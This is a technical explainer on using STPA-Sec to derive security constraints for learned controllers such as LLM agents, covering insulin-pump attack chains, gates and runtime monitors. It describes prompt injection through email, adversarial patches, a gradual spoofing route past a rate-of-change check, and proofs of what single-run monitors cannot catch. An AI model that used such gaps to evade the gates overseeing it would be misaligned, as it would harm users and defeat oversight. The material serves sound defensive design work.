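# Deriving security constraints for learned controllers from STPA-Sec loss scenarios

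## What STPA-Sec produces and why learned controllers are a special case

STPA-Sec (System-Theoretic Process Analysis for Security) is a method for finding how an attacker could bring a system into a harmful state and what requirements would prevent it. It extends STPA, a hazard analysis developed by Nancy Leveson and colleagues at MIT that engineers now use on aircraft, nuclear plants and medical devices. Both methods treat a system as a set of control loops in which one part issues commands, another carries them out, and information about the result comes back. The analysis ends with a list of loss scenarios, each describing how a harmful command could come about. Engineers use these scenarios to derive the constraints that the design has to meet.

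Most of the STPA-Sec literature assumes that a person or a conventional program issues the commands. Increasingly, a *learned controller* issues them. This is a component whose behaviour comes from training, such as a neural network that flies a drone or a language-model agent that sends email and operates software tools. The analysis can still be applied to such a system, but its output becomes doubtful because there may be no mechanism to enforce a constraint on a trained network.

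### The four steps

Leveson and Thomas (2018) divide STPA into four steps in their introductory handbook. An electronic gear selector in a car can illustrate them. The driver presses a button, and a computer decides whether to shift the transmission into Park, which locks it.

The analysis begins with losses and hazards. A *loss* is any outcome the stakeholders will not accept, such as injury, a wrecked car or, in other systems, the disclosure of private data. A *hazard* is a state of the system that leads to a loss under some worst-case conditions. For the gear selector, one hazard is that the car moves while the driver cannot control it. This is a hazard even on an empty street where nobody gets hurt, because the designers can influence the car but not the street. Leveson and Thomas advise listing at most seven to ten hazards and leaving causes out of the list.

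Next the analyst draws the *control structure*, a diagram of the controllers, the processes they control, the commands and the feedback. Here the computer is the controller, the car is the controlled process, Shift-to-Park is the command and wheel speed is the feedback. The controller contains a *control algorithm*, which selects commands, and a *process model*, which holds the controller's assumptions about the controlled process, such as that the car is standing still. An arrow in the diagram means only that a channel exists. In the handbook's words, a control structure "does not assume obedience", and much of the later work examines what happens when a command is not carried out or the feedback is false.

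The third step looks for *unsafe control actions* (UCAs), commands that lead to a hazard in a particular context. Thomas (2025), in *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios*, gives the example of a computer that provides the Shift-to-Park command while the vehicle is moving. The context matters because no engineer would have designed in a command that was always unsafe. The controller can also fail to give a needed command, so that a car on a hill rolls away, or give it too early or too late. A command with a duration, such as braking, can stop too soon or go on too long. Leveson and Thomas call these categories provably complete, but an analyst may still miss cases within them. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), a recent attempt to apply the method to AI, acknowledges that no hazard analysis can guarantee finding every case.

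The fourth step produces *loss scenarios*, which explain how each unsafe control action could happen. Suppose the car slides on ice with its wheels locked. The sensor correctly reports a wheel speed of zero, so the process model shows the car as stationary. The driver's sleeve then catches the button, and the computer shifts into Park. A complete scenario also covers commands that were right when the controller sent them but went wrong afterwards.

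No component failed in the icy-road story, and real losses can happen the same way. The Mars Polar Lander deployed its legs during descent as planned. The movement shook the footpad sensors, which sent a momentary touchdown signal, and the computer shut down the descent engines, as specified, some 40 metres above the surface. Thomas points out that the software had no requirement to block engine cutoff without an active landing indication. The safety assessment had concentrated on component failures and missed this omission.

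The engineers then turn each scenario into a *security constraint*, a requirement that, if met, prevents the scenario or stops it from leading to a hazard.

### The attacker as one more cause

Young and Leveson (2013) introduced STPA-Sec in *Systems thinking for safety and security*. They proposed centring security analysis on the system structure that lets a vulnerable state arise, rather than on threats. On this view, a threat exploits a state that the design should have ruled out.

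STPA-Sec starts from the losses to be prevented, whereas conventional security work tends to start from the attackers. Conventional analysts list the likely attackers, guess at their motives and skills, trace the routes they might take and put barriers across them. That list is long and speculative, and a barrier built for a sophisticated adversary may not stop an unskilled one who happens upon an error in the requirements. The list of losses is much shorter, and designers have far more control over the system than over its attackers. The harm also doesn't depend on intent. An air-defence crew that mistakes a friendly aircraft for an enemy may fire on it whether the identification signal dropped out by accident or somebody forged it.

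Leveson and Thomas state that analysts draw the control structure and find unsafe control actions in exactly the same way for safety, security and privacy. The analyst adds an adversary to the possible causes only in the fourth step. The team doesn't need knowledge about attacks until then, but someone on it still has to know what an attacker can do to a camera or a mail queue.

Walsh, Schulker and Cunningham (2026) write in *Operationalizing Wargaming for STPA-SEC of AI-Enabled Systems* that accidents and attacks arise from the same design flaws and differ mainly in malice, and that fixing a flaw may prevent both. However, a fix that prevents an accident may not stop an attack. A second sensor of the same make covers a random breakdown, but an attacker who has learned to fool one sensor can fool the other in the same way. Attackers also look for the bad conditions that, in an accident, come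 together by chance.

### Where a scenario can start

A scenario can begin at four places in the loop: the inputs and feedback, the controller with its algorithm and process model, the command path, and the controlled process. Leveson and Thomas add one security question at each. For information and commands in transit, they ask how an adversary could inject, spoof, tamper with, intercept or read them. For the algorithm, they ask whether an adversary could have introduced the flaw. In their worked example, an aircraft's automatic brake that should engage on landing, the wording changes little when an attacker is added.

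| Where the scenario starts | Without an attacker | With an attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs and feedback | Filtering delays the wheel-speed signal | A denial-of-service attack delays the wheel-speed signal |
| Control algorithm | Slow processing makes the brake command late | An adversary has planted the flaw that makes it late |
| Command path | A wiring error keeps the command from the brakes | A denial-of-service attack blocks the command |
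| Controlled process | An earlier command left the brakes in alternate mode | An adversary injects the command that puts them there |

Thomas also distinguishes scenarios in which the input correctly shows the true state and the controller issues the unsafe command anyway from scenarios in which the input fails to show the true state. This distinction matters a good deal for AI. When an email contains hidden instructions for a language-model agent, the problem is how the agent handles an accurate input. The mail system delivers the email exactly as sent, and the agent acts on the attacker's text. Encrypting the channel would not help, because nobody tampered with it.

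The classification also depends on which components the analyst treats as part of the controller. Printed patterns can make an image classifier miss a person in plain view. If the classifier steers the drone directly, this error is unsafe behaviour by the controller. If it only reports detections to a separate planner, as in the drone system that Walsh and colleagues describe, the same error is bad feedback, and the planner's designers can ask for a second source of information.

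### What changes when the controller is learned

Walsh and colleagues identify three differences between AI models and traditional software. AI models take raw, high-dimensional data instead of structured inputs, use statistical models instead of explicit logic, and learn from data instead of following programmed rules. Each difference undermines something that STPA's fourth step normally relies on.

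In this step, the analyst asks why the controller would make this decision. Thomas's quick method is to ask the people who know the system. On one real project, the experts produced usable answers in under 15 minutes, such as "it is designed to default to this setting when that signal is missing". A neural network has no readable rules of this sort, because no one wrote them. Its engineers can describe how they trained it and how it scored, but they usually cannot name the rule that produced a given bad output. In Thomas's more rigorous method, the analyst divides the controller into responsibilities, algorithm, process model, interpretation of inputs and internal modes, and looks for a cause in each, but a neural network does not have these separate parts.

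The process model is also harder to locate in a learned controller. In ordinary software, it may be stored in the program's variables, as Leveson (2026) notes in *A powerful new approach to loss prevention*. The car's computer might have a variable called "stationary", and an engineer can log it, test it, or require a second reading before it changes. In a trained network, whatever corresponds to "the car is standing still" is spread over a very large number of weights, the numerical settings that training produces, and nobody designed a place for it.

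Because data determine a learned controller's behaviour, anyone who can influence the data can influence the controller. Walsh and colleagues list poisoned training data, malicious prompts and adversarial patches as attack surfaces that traditional systems lack. The dependence on data also makes repair indirect. A programmer can add a missing condition to conventional code, but an engineer who finds a bad response in a network has to add examples, retrain it and check whether any other behaviour has changed.

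Most learned controllers also have no written specification of the correct output for each input. People use learning largely because they cannot write one. Leveson argues that most software-related losses today come from errors in the requirements, where the program does exactly what its developers intended but the intended behaviour is unsafe. In those cases, engineers can at least correct the requirements document. *Runtime Safety Engineering for AI-Driven Autonomous Mobile Robots* (Negri, 2026) observes that classical machine-safety standards likewise assume that designers have fully specified behaviour at design time. For a learned controller, the training examples take the place of a specification, but they do not define the correct output for cases they do not contain.

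One fair objection to treating learned controllers as a special case is that STPA has always dealt with people, whose rules nobody can read either. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* notes that humans and AI are both "grown" and both run on large networks that are "somewhat inscrutable black boxes". It also names differences, including speed and the scale on which deception could spread, and it considers AI only as the thing being controlled, leaving automated AI controllers out of scope. The comparison is sound within those limits. Engineers wrote procedures and trained crews, but where a single mistake could be fatal, they also added safeguards that didn't rely on people following the rules. For example, reverse thrust in flight is dangerous, so aircraft software keeps pilots from deploying it until signals such as weight on the wheels indicate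 a landing. The software enforces the requirement "do not reverse thrust in the air" even when a pilot makes a mistake.

Some requirements constrain the controller alone, such as "The automatic brake must not engage during a normal takeoff." In a conventional brake computer, a programmer implements this as a condition in the code, and a reviewer can find the line. A neural network has no such line to check, although training may make the unwanted command rare, perhaps very rare. The requirement is worded the same way for both controllers, so a design can pass review even though nothing enforces one of its constraints.

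### Three grades of constraint

The component that makes a constraint hold is its *enforcement point*. For every constraint on a learned controller, an analyst therefore has to identify the enforcement point and determine whether it still works when the network produces its worst possible output. The possible answers fall into three grades.

An office agent that reads a company's mail and sends replies must not send customer records outside the company. If the mail server, which the agent cannot alter, refuses any message from the agent to an outside address, this constraint is *enforceable*, meaning that it holds whatever the agent's neural network outputs, given named assumptions. Here, the assumptions are that the agent can send data out only by mail and that no colleague's mailbox forwards messages automatically. The server acts as a *gate*, an enforcement point that allows, blocks or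 replaces a command before it takes effect. It can do this reliably because whether an address is outside the company is a *checkable fact*, a condition that a gate can decide exactly from data it can trust. Computer scientists have shown formally why some constraints cannot be made enforceable.

If the agent has to write to customers, that rule is useless, and the designers need a way to decide whether a given message contains somebody else's records. No exact test exists for this, but they can add a *judge*, a learned classifier that estimates the answer, and try it on a few thousand sample messages. The constraint is then *measured*, meaning that an error rate on tested cases supports it. That rate describes only the tested cases, and an attacker will write messages unlike them and keep using the ones that get through.

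Finally, suppose a constraint's only support is a line in the agent's instructions telling it to keep customer records confidential, and nobody has tested how often the agent complies. The constraint is then an *aspiration*, supported by neither a mechanism nor a measurement. The instruction may well help, but nobody knows how much.

The constraint was worded the same way in all three cases. A grade therefore depends on both the constraint and where it is enforced, and it can change when an engineer moves a check from the model's instructions to the mail server.

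A measured constraint should not be treated as a probabilistic guarantee. Some aviation requirements set limits such as fewer than five losses of all wheel braking in ten million flights, and Leveson and Thomas argue that heavy use of software makes it impossible to ensure that such limits hold. A classifier's test result provides even less assurance, because it only describes performance on a sample.

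An enforceable constraint can still be wrong. When one aircraft landed on a very wet runway, its wheels hydroplaned and the landing signals did not register. The software, as designed, kept the pilots from using the thrust reversers, and the aircraft ran off the end of the runway. Every new enforcement point is another controller whose process model can be wrong, so *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025), a guide to using STPA on machine-learning software, has engineers repeat the analysis each time they add one.

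## How to turn a loss scenario into a constraint

Early in an analysis, constraints are easy to derive. Leveson and Thomas invert each hazard, so "aircraft violate minimum separation" becomes a requirement to keep minimum separation. They turn each unsafe control action into a constraint on its controller in the same way. A loss scenario, however, has no single opposite, because it runs through several steps and an engineer could interrupt it at any of them. The choice of step determines which component has to interrupt the scenario and whether that component can.

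Hallajiyan, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *SAMD*, describe an automated insulin system that makes a good test case. A glucose meter takes a reading, say every five minutes, and sends it to the patient's phone over Bluetooth. The phone passes it to a machine-learning model in the cloud. The model predicts an insulin dose, which the phone forwards to a pump. Attackers could alter data on the Bluetooth link, inside the phone or between the phone and the cloud, and electromagnetic interference can disturb the meter or the pump. The parts come from different manufacturers and the patient often puts them together, so the company that trained the model may not know which meter will supply its readings.

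### Writing the scenario as a chain

The figures in this example are illustrative. The patient's true glucose is 95 mg/dL, the target is 110, and one unit of insulin lowers glucose by 50. At 95 the patient needs no correction. If an attacker replaces the reading with 310, the standard correction formula gives a dose of (310 − 110) / 50 = 4 units. A trained model would not use a formula this simple, but any model that doses sensibly for a true glucose of 310 will output a similar dose.

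Written as a chain, the scenario has four links:

1. **Access.** The attacker gets onto the Bluetooth connection between the meter and the phone.
2. **Corrupted element.** The attacker replaces the reading of 95 with 310, and the phone forwards it to the model.
3. **Command.** The model commands 4 units when the patient needs none.
4. **Hazard.** The pump delivers the dose, and the patient has more insulin in the body than the glucose level calls for.

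The loss is injury or death. By the example's figures, four units would lower glucose by 200, more than twice the patient's current level.

Each link in a loss scenario needs a reason. Leveson and Thomas give a deliberately unfinished scenario in which the brakes do not engage because the touchdown indication never arrives, and in a note they ask why. "The model receives a false reading" is unfinished in the same way. Until the analyst writes down how the reading became false, nobody can tell whether encryption, shielding or a different meter would have helped.

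Leveson and Thomas say the most common mistake at this step is to list single causes, such as "sensor failure", instead of scenarios. The same mistake appears in scenarios written by language models. Raeisdanaei, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA*, had GPT-4o write 50 scenarios for an aircraft's wheel-braking system, and reviewers rated 49 of them correct and useful. One reads, "Structural failure of aircraft wing results in loss of airframe integrity." It includes no controller or command, so there is no causal link for a constraint to break. Another 22 concerned hazards borrowed from other example systems, including a satellite that cannot collect data, and the reviewers passed all 22. The sentences may well be true, but that isn't enough to derive a constraint from them.

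SAMD, a tool built by Hallajiyan and colleagues, gets closer to a usable chain. It searches a medical device's documents for the technologies the device relies on, then looks up the ten most recent entries for each in a public vulnerability database. A language model keeps the entries that could let an attacker feed the device false data. GPT-4o then writes an attack in five fixed stages, from reconnaissance to the effect on the patient. Hallajiyan and colleagues ran SAMD on five devices that the US Food and Drug Administration had cleared, including an insulin-dosing app and a program that detects eye disease in diabetics.

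SAMD identified all 30 technologies named in the documents and no others, for a reported precision of 100%. Of the 57 vulnerabilities it kept, the researchers confirmed 36 by hand, a precision of 63.2%. Two other language models then judged the 36 attack scenarios written from the confirmed vulnerabilities, and a scenario counted as correct only if both accepted every step. The reported accuracy of 95.3% is an average over devices, so a device with one scenario counts as much as the eye-disease program, which had 17 scenarios and a rate of 76.5%. Counted by scenario, about 32 of the 36 passed, or 89%. People graded only five scenarios, to choose which model would write the rest.

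The tool's filter also discards vulnerabilities that only let an attacker interrupt a service, because the researchers set out to study false data. A patient whose glucose really is 310 can be harmed if the pump never delivers the dose, so an analyst would have to add that scenario by hand.

### A candidate for each link

With the chain on paper, the engineer goes down it and writes at least one constraint for each place where it could break. For the insulin system, four candidates come readily:

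- **C-1, authenticated readings:** The dosing service shall discard any reading that does not carry a valid signature from the patient's own meter.
- **C-2, rate-of-change check:** The dosing service shall withhold a correction dose when a reading differs by more than 20 mg/dL from the one it accepted five minutes earlier.
- **C-3, dose cap:** The pump shall not deliver more than 1 unit of correction insulin in any four hours.
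- **C-4:** The model shall not act on false data.

C-1 does not remove the attacker from the Bluetooth link, but it makes the altered reading useless to the attacker. C-2 stops a suspicious reading from producing a dose, and C-4 requires the model to do that by itself. C-3 lets the bad command through but limits its effect.

Analysts can easily stop at preventing the hazard, so it helps to prompt them for other options. *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* uses four: prevent the hazard, make it less likely, make it less likely to cause a loss, or limit how bad the loss is. For its test case, a chat assistant that recommends hiking trails, the researchers collected 10 to 15 possible designs for each hazard with a language model's help. They note that some may be impractical, costly or not effective enough, and people had to choose among them.

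Leveson and Thomas offer a sentence form for the later part of the chain: if the hazard occurs, then the system must do something to prevent or reduce the loss. For insulin, that might be "if the pump has delivered too much insulin, the system shall detect it and alert the patient." This constraint is difficult to meet because the system would detect the overdose from a falling glucose reading, and in this scenario the attacker controls the readings.

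In the same handbook, Leveson and Thomas warn against putting a solution into a constraint too early. Their top-level constraint requires aircraft to detect a loss of separation and avoid collision, without mentioning a collision-avoidance system, because naming one would rule out better ideas. C-1 to C-3 do name solutions, which is consistent with this warning because by this stage the analyst knows how the loss comes about and is choosing a remedy. The solution-free version still belongs in the file, one level up, so that a later team can replace the dose cap knowing what it was for.

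Published tools mostly leave this step to people. Hallajiyan and colleagues leave countermeasures to the designers, though they sketch some for one scenario, in which an attacker exploits a flaw in an image viewer on a clinic's network and changes the exposure of eye photographs, so the neural network assesses the disease incorrectly. They suggest hardening the model against altered images, authenticating the image metadata, requiring secure local networks, or restricting use of that viewer. Hardening the model would at best lower an error rate. Requiring secure local networks doesn't specify who must do what, and banning the viewer wouldn't prevent the same attack through another flawed viewer. Authentication comes closest to a finished constraint because a program could refuse every image that fails it, provided the check also covers the picture itself.

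### Who acts, on what signal, and how fast

Engineers can implement a candidate constraint once it specifies five more details: the enforcement point, the trigger, the response, the time limit, and the assumptions under which it works. For the first three insulin constraints, these details might be as follows.

| | C-1, authenticated readings | C-2, rate-of-change check | C-3, dose cap |
|---|---|---|---|
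| Enforcement point | Conventional program in front of the model | Conventional program in front of the model | Pump firmware |
| Trigger | Signature missing or invalid | Change of more than 20 mg/dL in five minutes | Next dose would take the four-hour total above 1 unit |
| Response | Discard the reading and alert the patient | Withhold the correction and ask for a manual measurement | Deliver only what remains under the cap and alert the patient |
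| Time limit | Before the model receives the reading; alert within a minute | Before a dose leaves the service; request within a minute | Before delivery starts |
| Assumptions | The attacker lacks the meter's key and cannot reuse old readings; the meter measures correctly | The last accepted reading was true | The pump's counter and clock are intact; nobody can change the cap remotely |

C-4 leaves nearly every row empty. Its enforcement point would have to be the model, but the model cannot observe the trigger, a false reading, because a forged 310 looks exactly like a true one.

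Filling in the assumptions often reveals that a constraint is weak. C-2 compares each reading with the last accepted one, so it works only if that one was true. An attacker who knows the limit can raise the reading by 20 at a time and get from 95 to 310 in 11 readings, a little under an hour, without setting off the check. C-2 still stops clumsy attacks and many sensor faults, but the analyst should record it as a constraint on sudden changes because it doesn't establish that a reading is genuine.

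The numbers in C-3 need the same treatment. If the cap applied to each dose instead of the four-hour total, a pump that received a new command every five minutes could deliver 12 units in an hour without exceeding it. Even with a cap on the four-hour total, one unit would take the patient in the example from 95 to 45, and doctors regard anything below 70 as low. Keeping that patient at 70 would require a cap of half a unit, which is an eighth of what a patient with a true reading of 310 needs, so no single cap works for both patients. C-3 can make the attack much less harmful, but on these figures it cannot prevent all the harm, so the designers also need C-1 or something like it.

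An enforcement point has to be a real component of the system, but the control diagram in STPA shows functions. One box labelled "dosing controller" may cover a phone app, a cloud service and the network between them. STPA-SafeSec, a variant of the method that Ivo Friedberg and colleagues published in 2017, therefore adds a second diagram. Analysts map the control loop onto the devices and connections that implement it, then trace each constraint to the components it concerns. For C-3, the phone and the pump could both count units, but a cap in the phone no longer holds once an attacker takes over the phone.

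In *Who Analyses the Analyser?*, Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues (2026) implemented this mapping in code. They ran STPA on their own tool, which uses language models to draft STPA analyses. In one scenario, somebody emails a report that still contains unresolved errors. An export function enforces the resulting constraint. If automatic checks find any error, the function blocks the PDF and the email unless an engineer enters a written justification, which the tool records. The working files stay available so the engineer can find and repair the fault.

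They derived eight such principles and listed the code that enforces each one. An automated test confirms that the listed code exists. Seven of the entries are specific, such as a log file, a recorded version number or the export function. The eighth principle is that hidden instructions in a system description must not steer the analysis, but the only mechanism listed for it is "prompt-injection resistance", which restates the goal. The test still passes because it can check that code exists, but not that the code would stop an attack.

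### Analysing what was added

The analyst then takes each new enforcement point through the third and fourth steps. The rate-of-change check has one command, to withhold a dose, which is unsafe when the patient needs insulin. In ordinary use, a meter may drop out during a meal and come back with a true reading far above the last one. A carelessly written check would ignore the time gap and reject the new reading.

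An attacker can also use the check to harm the patient. Suppose the attacker gradually raises the reading to 310 over an hour, then stops. If the next genuine reading is 95, the check rejects it because it is 215 below the last accepted value. The harm then depends on the response the engineer chose. If the service falls back on the last accepted value, it keeps dosing for 310. If it withholds the correction and asks for a manual measurement, the attack ends. The second response has a drawback too, because an attacker who keeps sending absurd readings can stop the patient from getting any correction until somebody measures by hand. The analyst records that as a new scenario and repeats the process.

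*From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* gives an example of this from a much less dangerous system, a trail assistant. The researchers had added a monitoring dashboard, and the design looked finished. They then analysed the dashboard as a controller, asking what would happen if its command came late or not at all. They found that nothing in the design made an operator look at the dashboard regularly, and that frequent notifications might lead the operator to stop paying attention. They added automatic alerts, a procedure for removing false ones, and a named person to check in with the operator each month.

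The repetition stops when the remaining scenarios need assumptions that the stakeholders will accept in writing. The analysis itself does not show when this point has been reached.

### Keeping the trace

Leveson and Thomas put a reference in brackets after every item, which links each constraint to the unsafe control action behind it, each action to a hazard, and each hazard to a loss. For the dose cap, the trace runs from the pump firmware to C-3, the Bluetooth scenario, the command for 4 units when none are needed, excess insulin, and finally injury or death.

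The trace is useful when something changes. If the manufacturer replaces the pump with a model that has no running total, an engineer can follow the references upward to see what protection has gone. The engineer can also follow them downward to find losses that no constraint addresses. Raeisdanaei and colleagues observe that teams commonly keep STPA results in Word or Excel, where such links are hard to maintain. Their approach is to store each loss, hazard and scenario as an object in the program's own code. In one of their examples, the software does not allow a component to be created unless somebody has assigned it at least one responsibility from the analysis. This guarantees that a link exists, but people still have to review whether it is the right one and audit the finished set of constraints.

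### Too many scenarios

Each control action can be unsafe in four ways, and each unsafe control action can come about through four types of scenario. Raeisdanaei and colleagues calculate that a small system with five components and 20 control actions could have up to 80 unsafe control actions and 320 loss scenarios. If each scenario produced three usable candidate constraints, as in the insulin example, the engineers would have up to 960 constraints.

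Automation has made scenarios much faster to produce, but it hasn't made constraints any easier to produce. For the eye-disease program, Hallajiyan and colleagues put the manual work at five and a half hours, and SAMD took about three minutes. The tool of Tetteh and colleagues creates an empty slot for every combination of controller, control action and type of unsafe action, has a language model fill it, and then opens one constraint slot for each unsafe control action found. The advantage is that no combination gets skipped. But when the tool was used to analyze itself, the model filled all 156 slots and marked none as inapplicable, though some types usually don't apply (a command with no duration cannot stop too soon). On three conventional control systems, the average number of unsafe control actions ranged from 45 to 183 depending on which company's model was used. A long list of unsafe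 control actions is therefore weak evidence that the system is dangerous or that the analysis was thorough.

Merging similar entries is the usual way to shorten a long list. The trail-assistant project reduced 1,159 hazards to 50 by having a language model group similar ones while people controlled the level of detail. Loss scenarios need more care than hazards do. A forged Bluetooth message and electromagnetic interference at the meter can both give the model a false reading of 310. The dose cap treats them the same way, but authentication addresses only the forged message, because a disturbed meter will sign its own wrong reading. It is safer to keep the scenarios separate and merge the constraints, so that one constraint lists every scenario it covers.

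Setting the three usable constraints against the places where an attacker could act gives a rough picture of what each is worth.

| Where the attacker acts | C-1, authenticated readings | C-2, rate-of-change check | C-3, cap in the pump |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bluetooth link from the meter | Stops altered readings | Stops sudden jumps | Limits the dose |
| Phone | Stops altered readings, but not altered doses | Stops sudden jumps in readings | Limits the dose |
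| Link between phone and cloud | Stops altered readings, but not altered doses | Stops sudden jumps in readings | Limits the dose |
| Meter, through interference | No effect | Stops sudden jumps | Limits the dose |
| Pump, through interference | No effect | No effect | Fails if the interference disturbs the pump's counter |

The cap helps in four rows out of five because every route to an overdose passes through the pump. It also covers attacks that nobody has thought of yet, as long as they end in a command to deliver insulin. It works well to start by constraining the last component that all the routes share, and then add earlier constraints for the scenarios that still do too much harm. The late constraint is less selective, however. The pump cannot distinguish a forged reading of 310 from a real one, so it withholds insulin in both cases, whereas authentication does not interfere with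 treatment when the readings are genuine.

A broad constraint also doesn't justify deleting the scenarios it covers. Leveson and Thomas tell analysts to keep an unsafe control action on the list even when a safeguard exists, because in the worst case the safeguard fails.

### Faults in the wording

Some constraints only negate the hazard. "The system shall not deliver insulin that the patient does not need" is a good top-level constraint, but it does not prevent any step in the Bluetooth scenario. The problem can also start with how the hazard is written. One of the 50 hazards for the trail assistant was that the system lacks a central dashboard, and one proposed remedy was to develop a central dashboard. If the hazard had described a state, such as wrong recommendations going unnoticed for weeks, the team could have compared a dashboard with other ways of noticing them.

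A constraint may also omit who must enforce it. Given only "Readings must be authenticated", the makers of the meter, the phone app and the dosing service could each assume that one of the others does the checking. For this reason, Tetteh and colleagues have their tool reject constraints in the passive voice and require the form "the controller shall".

The same tool also flags the untestable words "adequate" and "timely" as errors and prompts the user for a measurable condition, such as a warning within 200 milliseconds once a sensor passes a set threshold. Engineers often do not know the number at this stage. Leveson and Thomas write "TBD" in its place, as in a requirement to brake within TBD seconds of touchdown. This is much better than "promptly" because it shows that a number is missing.

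Automatic checks of this kind catch bad wording but little else. When the tool analysed itself, all 156 constraints had a measurable condition and a responsible controller, but no independent safety engineer has scored the results. A constraint can have the right form and still be impossible to meet. For example, the fourth insulin constraint could be rewritten as "the dosing model shall reject false readings within 200 milliseconds". That version has a named controller, an active verb and a number, but the model still has no way to recognise a false reading.

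## How to tell whether a constraint can be enforced

A well-worded constraint can still be unenforceable. To check, the analyst has to examine what information reaches the component meant to enforce it, when that information arrives, and what the component can do in response. Security researchers have worked on this problem since the early 1970s, mostly for operating systems. Many of their results also apply to learned controllers because the proofs don't depend on how the monitored program picks its next step.

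A gate that has to decide on each command at once can make a constraint enforceable only if the answer to each of these questions is yes:

1. Does every violation show in a finite record of a single run?
2. Can the enforcement point decide the condition from data it can trust?
3. Does every relevant command pass through the enforcement point, and is it out of reach of both the attacker and the network?
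4. Can it act before the effect becomes irreversible?
5. Is there a safe action to fall back on?

If the answer is no, the engineers usually have to reword the constraint, move it to another component or accept a measured error rate. The examples below fail in different places. Several come from *What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026), which analyzes an assistant that sends email and moves money for its user.

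| Constraint | Result |
|---|---|
| Transfers to any one recipient stay under a daily cap | Passes, given a trusted clock |
| After the user revokes access, the agent sends nothing | Passes |
| No email containing personal information goes to an unapproved recipient | No exact test for personal information |
| Every payment is eventually confirmed | No finite record proves a violation |
| The times a scheduling assistant offers do not depend on why a slot is busy | One run alone never shows a violation |
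| The mail server keeps the agent from sending files outside the company | Fails if the agent can also upload files |
| The agent recalls an email if the recipient turns out to be wrong | The recipient may already have read it |
| A drone executes no steering command while its position is uncertain | Doing nothing is not safe in flight |

### Violations that one run can show

Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) worked out the limits of mechanisms that watch a program step by step and stop it when the next step would break a policy. Firewalls and the access checks in operating systems work this way. Such a monitor has a record of the steps so far, but no information about what the program will do later or would have done with other inputs.

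Schneider derives three conditions that a policy must meet for a monitor to enforce it by stopping the program. First, whether a run complies must depend on that run alone. Second, once a partial run has violated the policy, no later step may undo the violation, because the program could stop before that step. Third, every violation must be detectable after a finite number of steps. Computer scientists call policies that meet these conditions *safety properties*, using "safety" more narrowly than in accident prevention.

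"Send no message after reading a file" is a safety property. A monitor can enforce it with a single bit of memory, which it sets when the program reads a file. Once the bit is set, the monitor blocks every attempt to send. "Every customer who pays receives the service" is not a safety property, because however long the customer has waited, the seller might still deliver. A monitor can stop a paid seller from doing anything else before delivering, but the seller could still comply by doing nothing. The constraint on confirming payments is not a safety property for the same reason.

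A monitor may also enforce a stricter policy that implies the one the engineers want. The original policy then still holds, but the monitor blocks some acceptable runs. In the extreme case, a policy that forbids everything satisfies any safety property but is useless.

Schneider's limit applies to monitors that observe a run, not to tools that analyse a program before it starts. An engineer who can prove that no possible run breaks the policy doesn't need a monitor. For a learned controller, engineers attempt such a proof by analysing the network's weights.

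### Violations that show only in a pair of runs

Some policies can only be checked by comparing runs. *Local Allow, Global Deny* (Pandey, Jain and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a scheduling assistant that may tell others which slots are free or busy, but may not let the reasons influence what it discloses. In one run, the user has an ordinary meeting and the assistant offers slot 10. In another, the meeting is a confidential interview and the assistant offers slot 11. The same slots are free in both runs, so neither offer looks wrong on its own, but comparing them shows that the offer changed with the reason.

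The constraint requires two runs with the same request and the same free/busy view to disclose the same thing. Pandey and colleagues prove that a monitor that sees one run at a time and never raises a false alarm cannot catch any violation of this constraint. A single run cannot differ from itself, so every run complies when taken alone. A monitor without false alarms never flags a compliant run, so it never flags anything. This result holds for any model used as the monitor.

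The researchers also tested nine language models on ten variants of the calendar case, running each variant three times per model. Judging one action at a time, eight models approved all 30 cases. The ninth, Kimi-K2.6, blocked three, but it also blocked one of 30 harmless cases. All nine blocked an openly malicious email forward every time, so they weren't approving everything. When the researchers showed the models both runs together, eight flagged all 30 pairs and Llama-4-Maverick flagged 17.

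Pandey and colleagues list three ways to detect such violations: accept false alarms, audit the assistant offline in varied situations, or compare runs during operation. Designers can also prevent the violations by generating each disclosure from the free/busy view alone, so that the reasons never reach the component that writes it. This requires an extra run and gives up any benefit from using the reasons.

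The theorem still leaves room for useful gates, because it counts any blocked compliant run as a false alarm. Suppose a gate lets the assistant offer only the earliest free slot. The gate checks one run at a time, yet it stops the reasons from affecting which slot the assistant offers. It would also block an assistant that always offers the latest slot, which complies with the rule, so it raises false alarms in the theorem's sense. Those false alarms may be acceptable for a calendar, but nobody is likely to find such a simple substitute when the disclosure is free text.

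Violations that build up over several actions are different, because one run may contain all the evidence. In 22 of 60 runs in another of their experiments, an agent built on Qwen3-30B disclosed more of a calendar than the user had agreed to, although each step was permitted. With a guard that compared each action with the task's purpose, this still happened in 20 of 60 runs. A guard that kept a running total of the agent's disclosures reduced this to zero and blocked none of 120 harmless runs.

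### Facts a gate can decide

Ray's assistant works under three policies. P1 forbids sending personal information to anyone outside an approved list. P2 caps the total the assistant may transfer to each recipient in a day. P3 forbids sending anything after the user revokes access.

Ray requires a gate to ensure that no action that takes effect breaks the policy, whatever the agent proposes. The gate must also not block or change any of the agent's proposals if they all comply. Ray proves that a gate can meet both requirements exactly when the policy is a safety property and the gate has enough memory to recognise a violation. The proof assumes that the gate gets correct values for the yes-or-no facts it uses.

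To enforce P2, the gate keeps a running total for each recipient and day. Suppose the cap is $500, and the agent has already sent a recipient $420 that day and proposes another $100. The gate computes a new total of $520, blocks the transfer and leaves the recorded total at $420. It would allow a transfer of $80. To enforce P3, the gate needs only a flag that it sets when the user revokes access. Neither check depends on the network's reasoning, so the results are the same whether the agent reached the proposal on its own or someone persuaded it.

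The guarantee depends on where the data come from. If the agent supplied the date, it could claim a new day before every transfer and reset its total to zero, so Ray has a trusted clock attach the date. The revocation must likewise reach the gate by a route that the agent cannot block. The gate also enforces the policy only as written. P2 caps each recipient separately, so an attacker with ten accounts could collect $500 on each. A cap on the day's total across all recipients would close that gap, and the gate could enforce it in the same way.

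A less obvious fault is a rule that never blocks anything because its conditions can't occur. Ray shows that no program can always tell whether a rule has this fault if the rules may use two counters that go down as well as up and test them for zero. If counters only go up and the rules compare them with fixed numbers, a program can tell, subject to a few further restrictions. This is a reason to give each day its own counter rather than reset an old one.

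### Identical inputs

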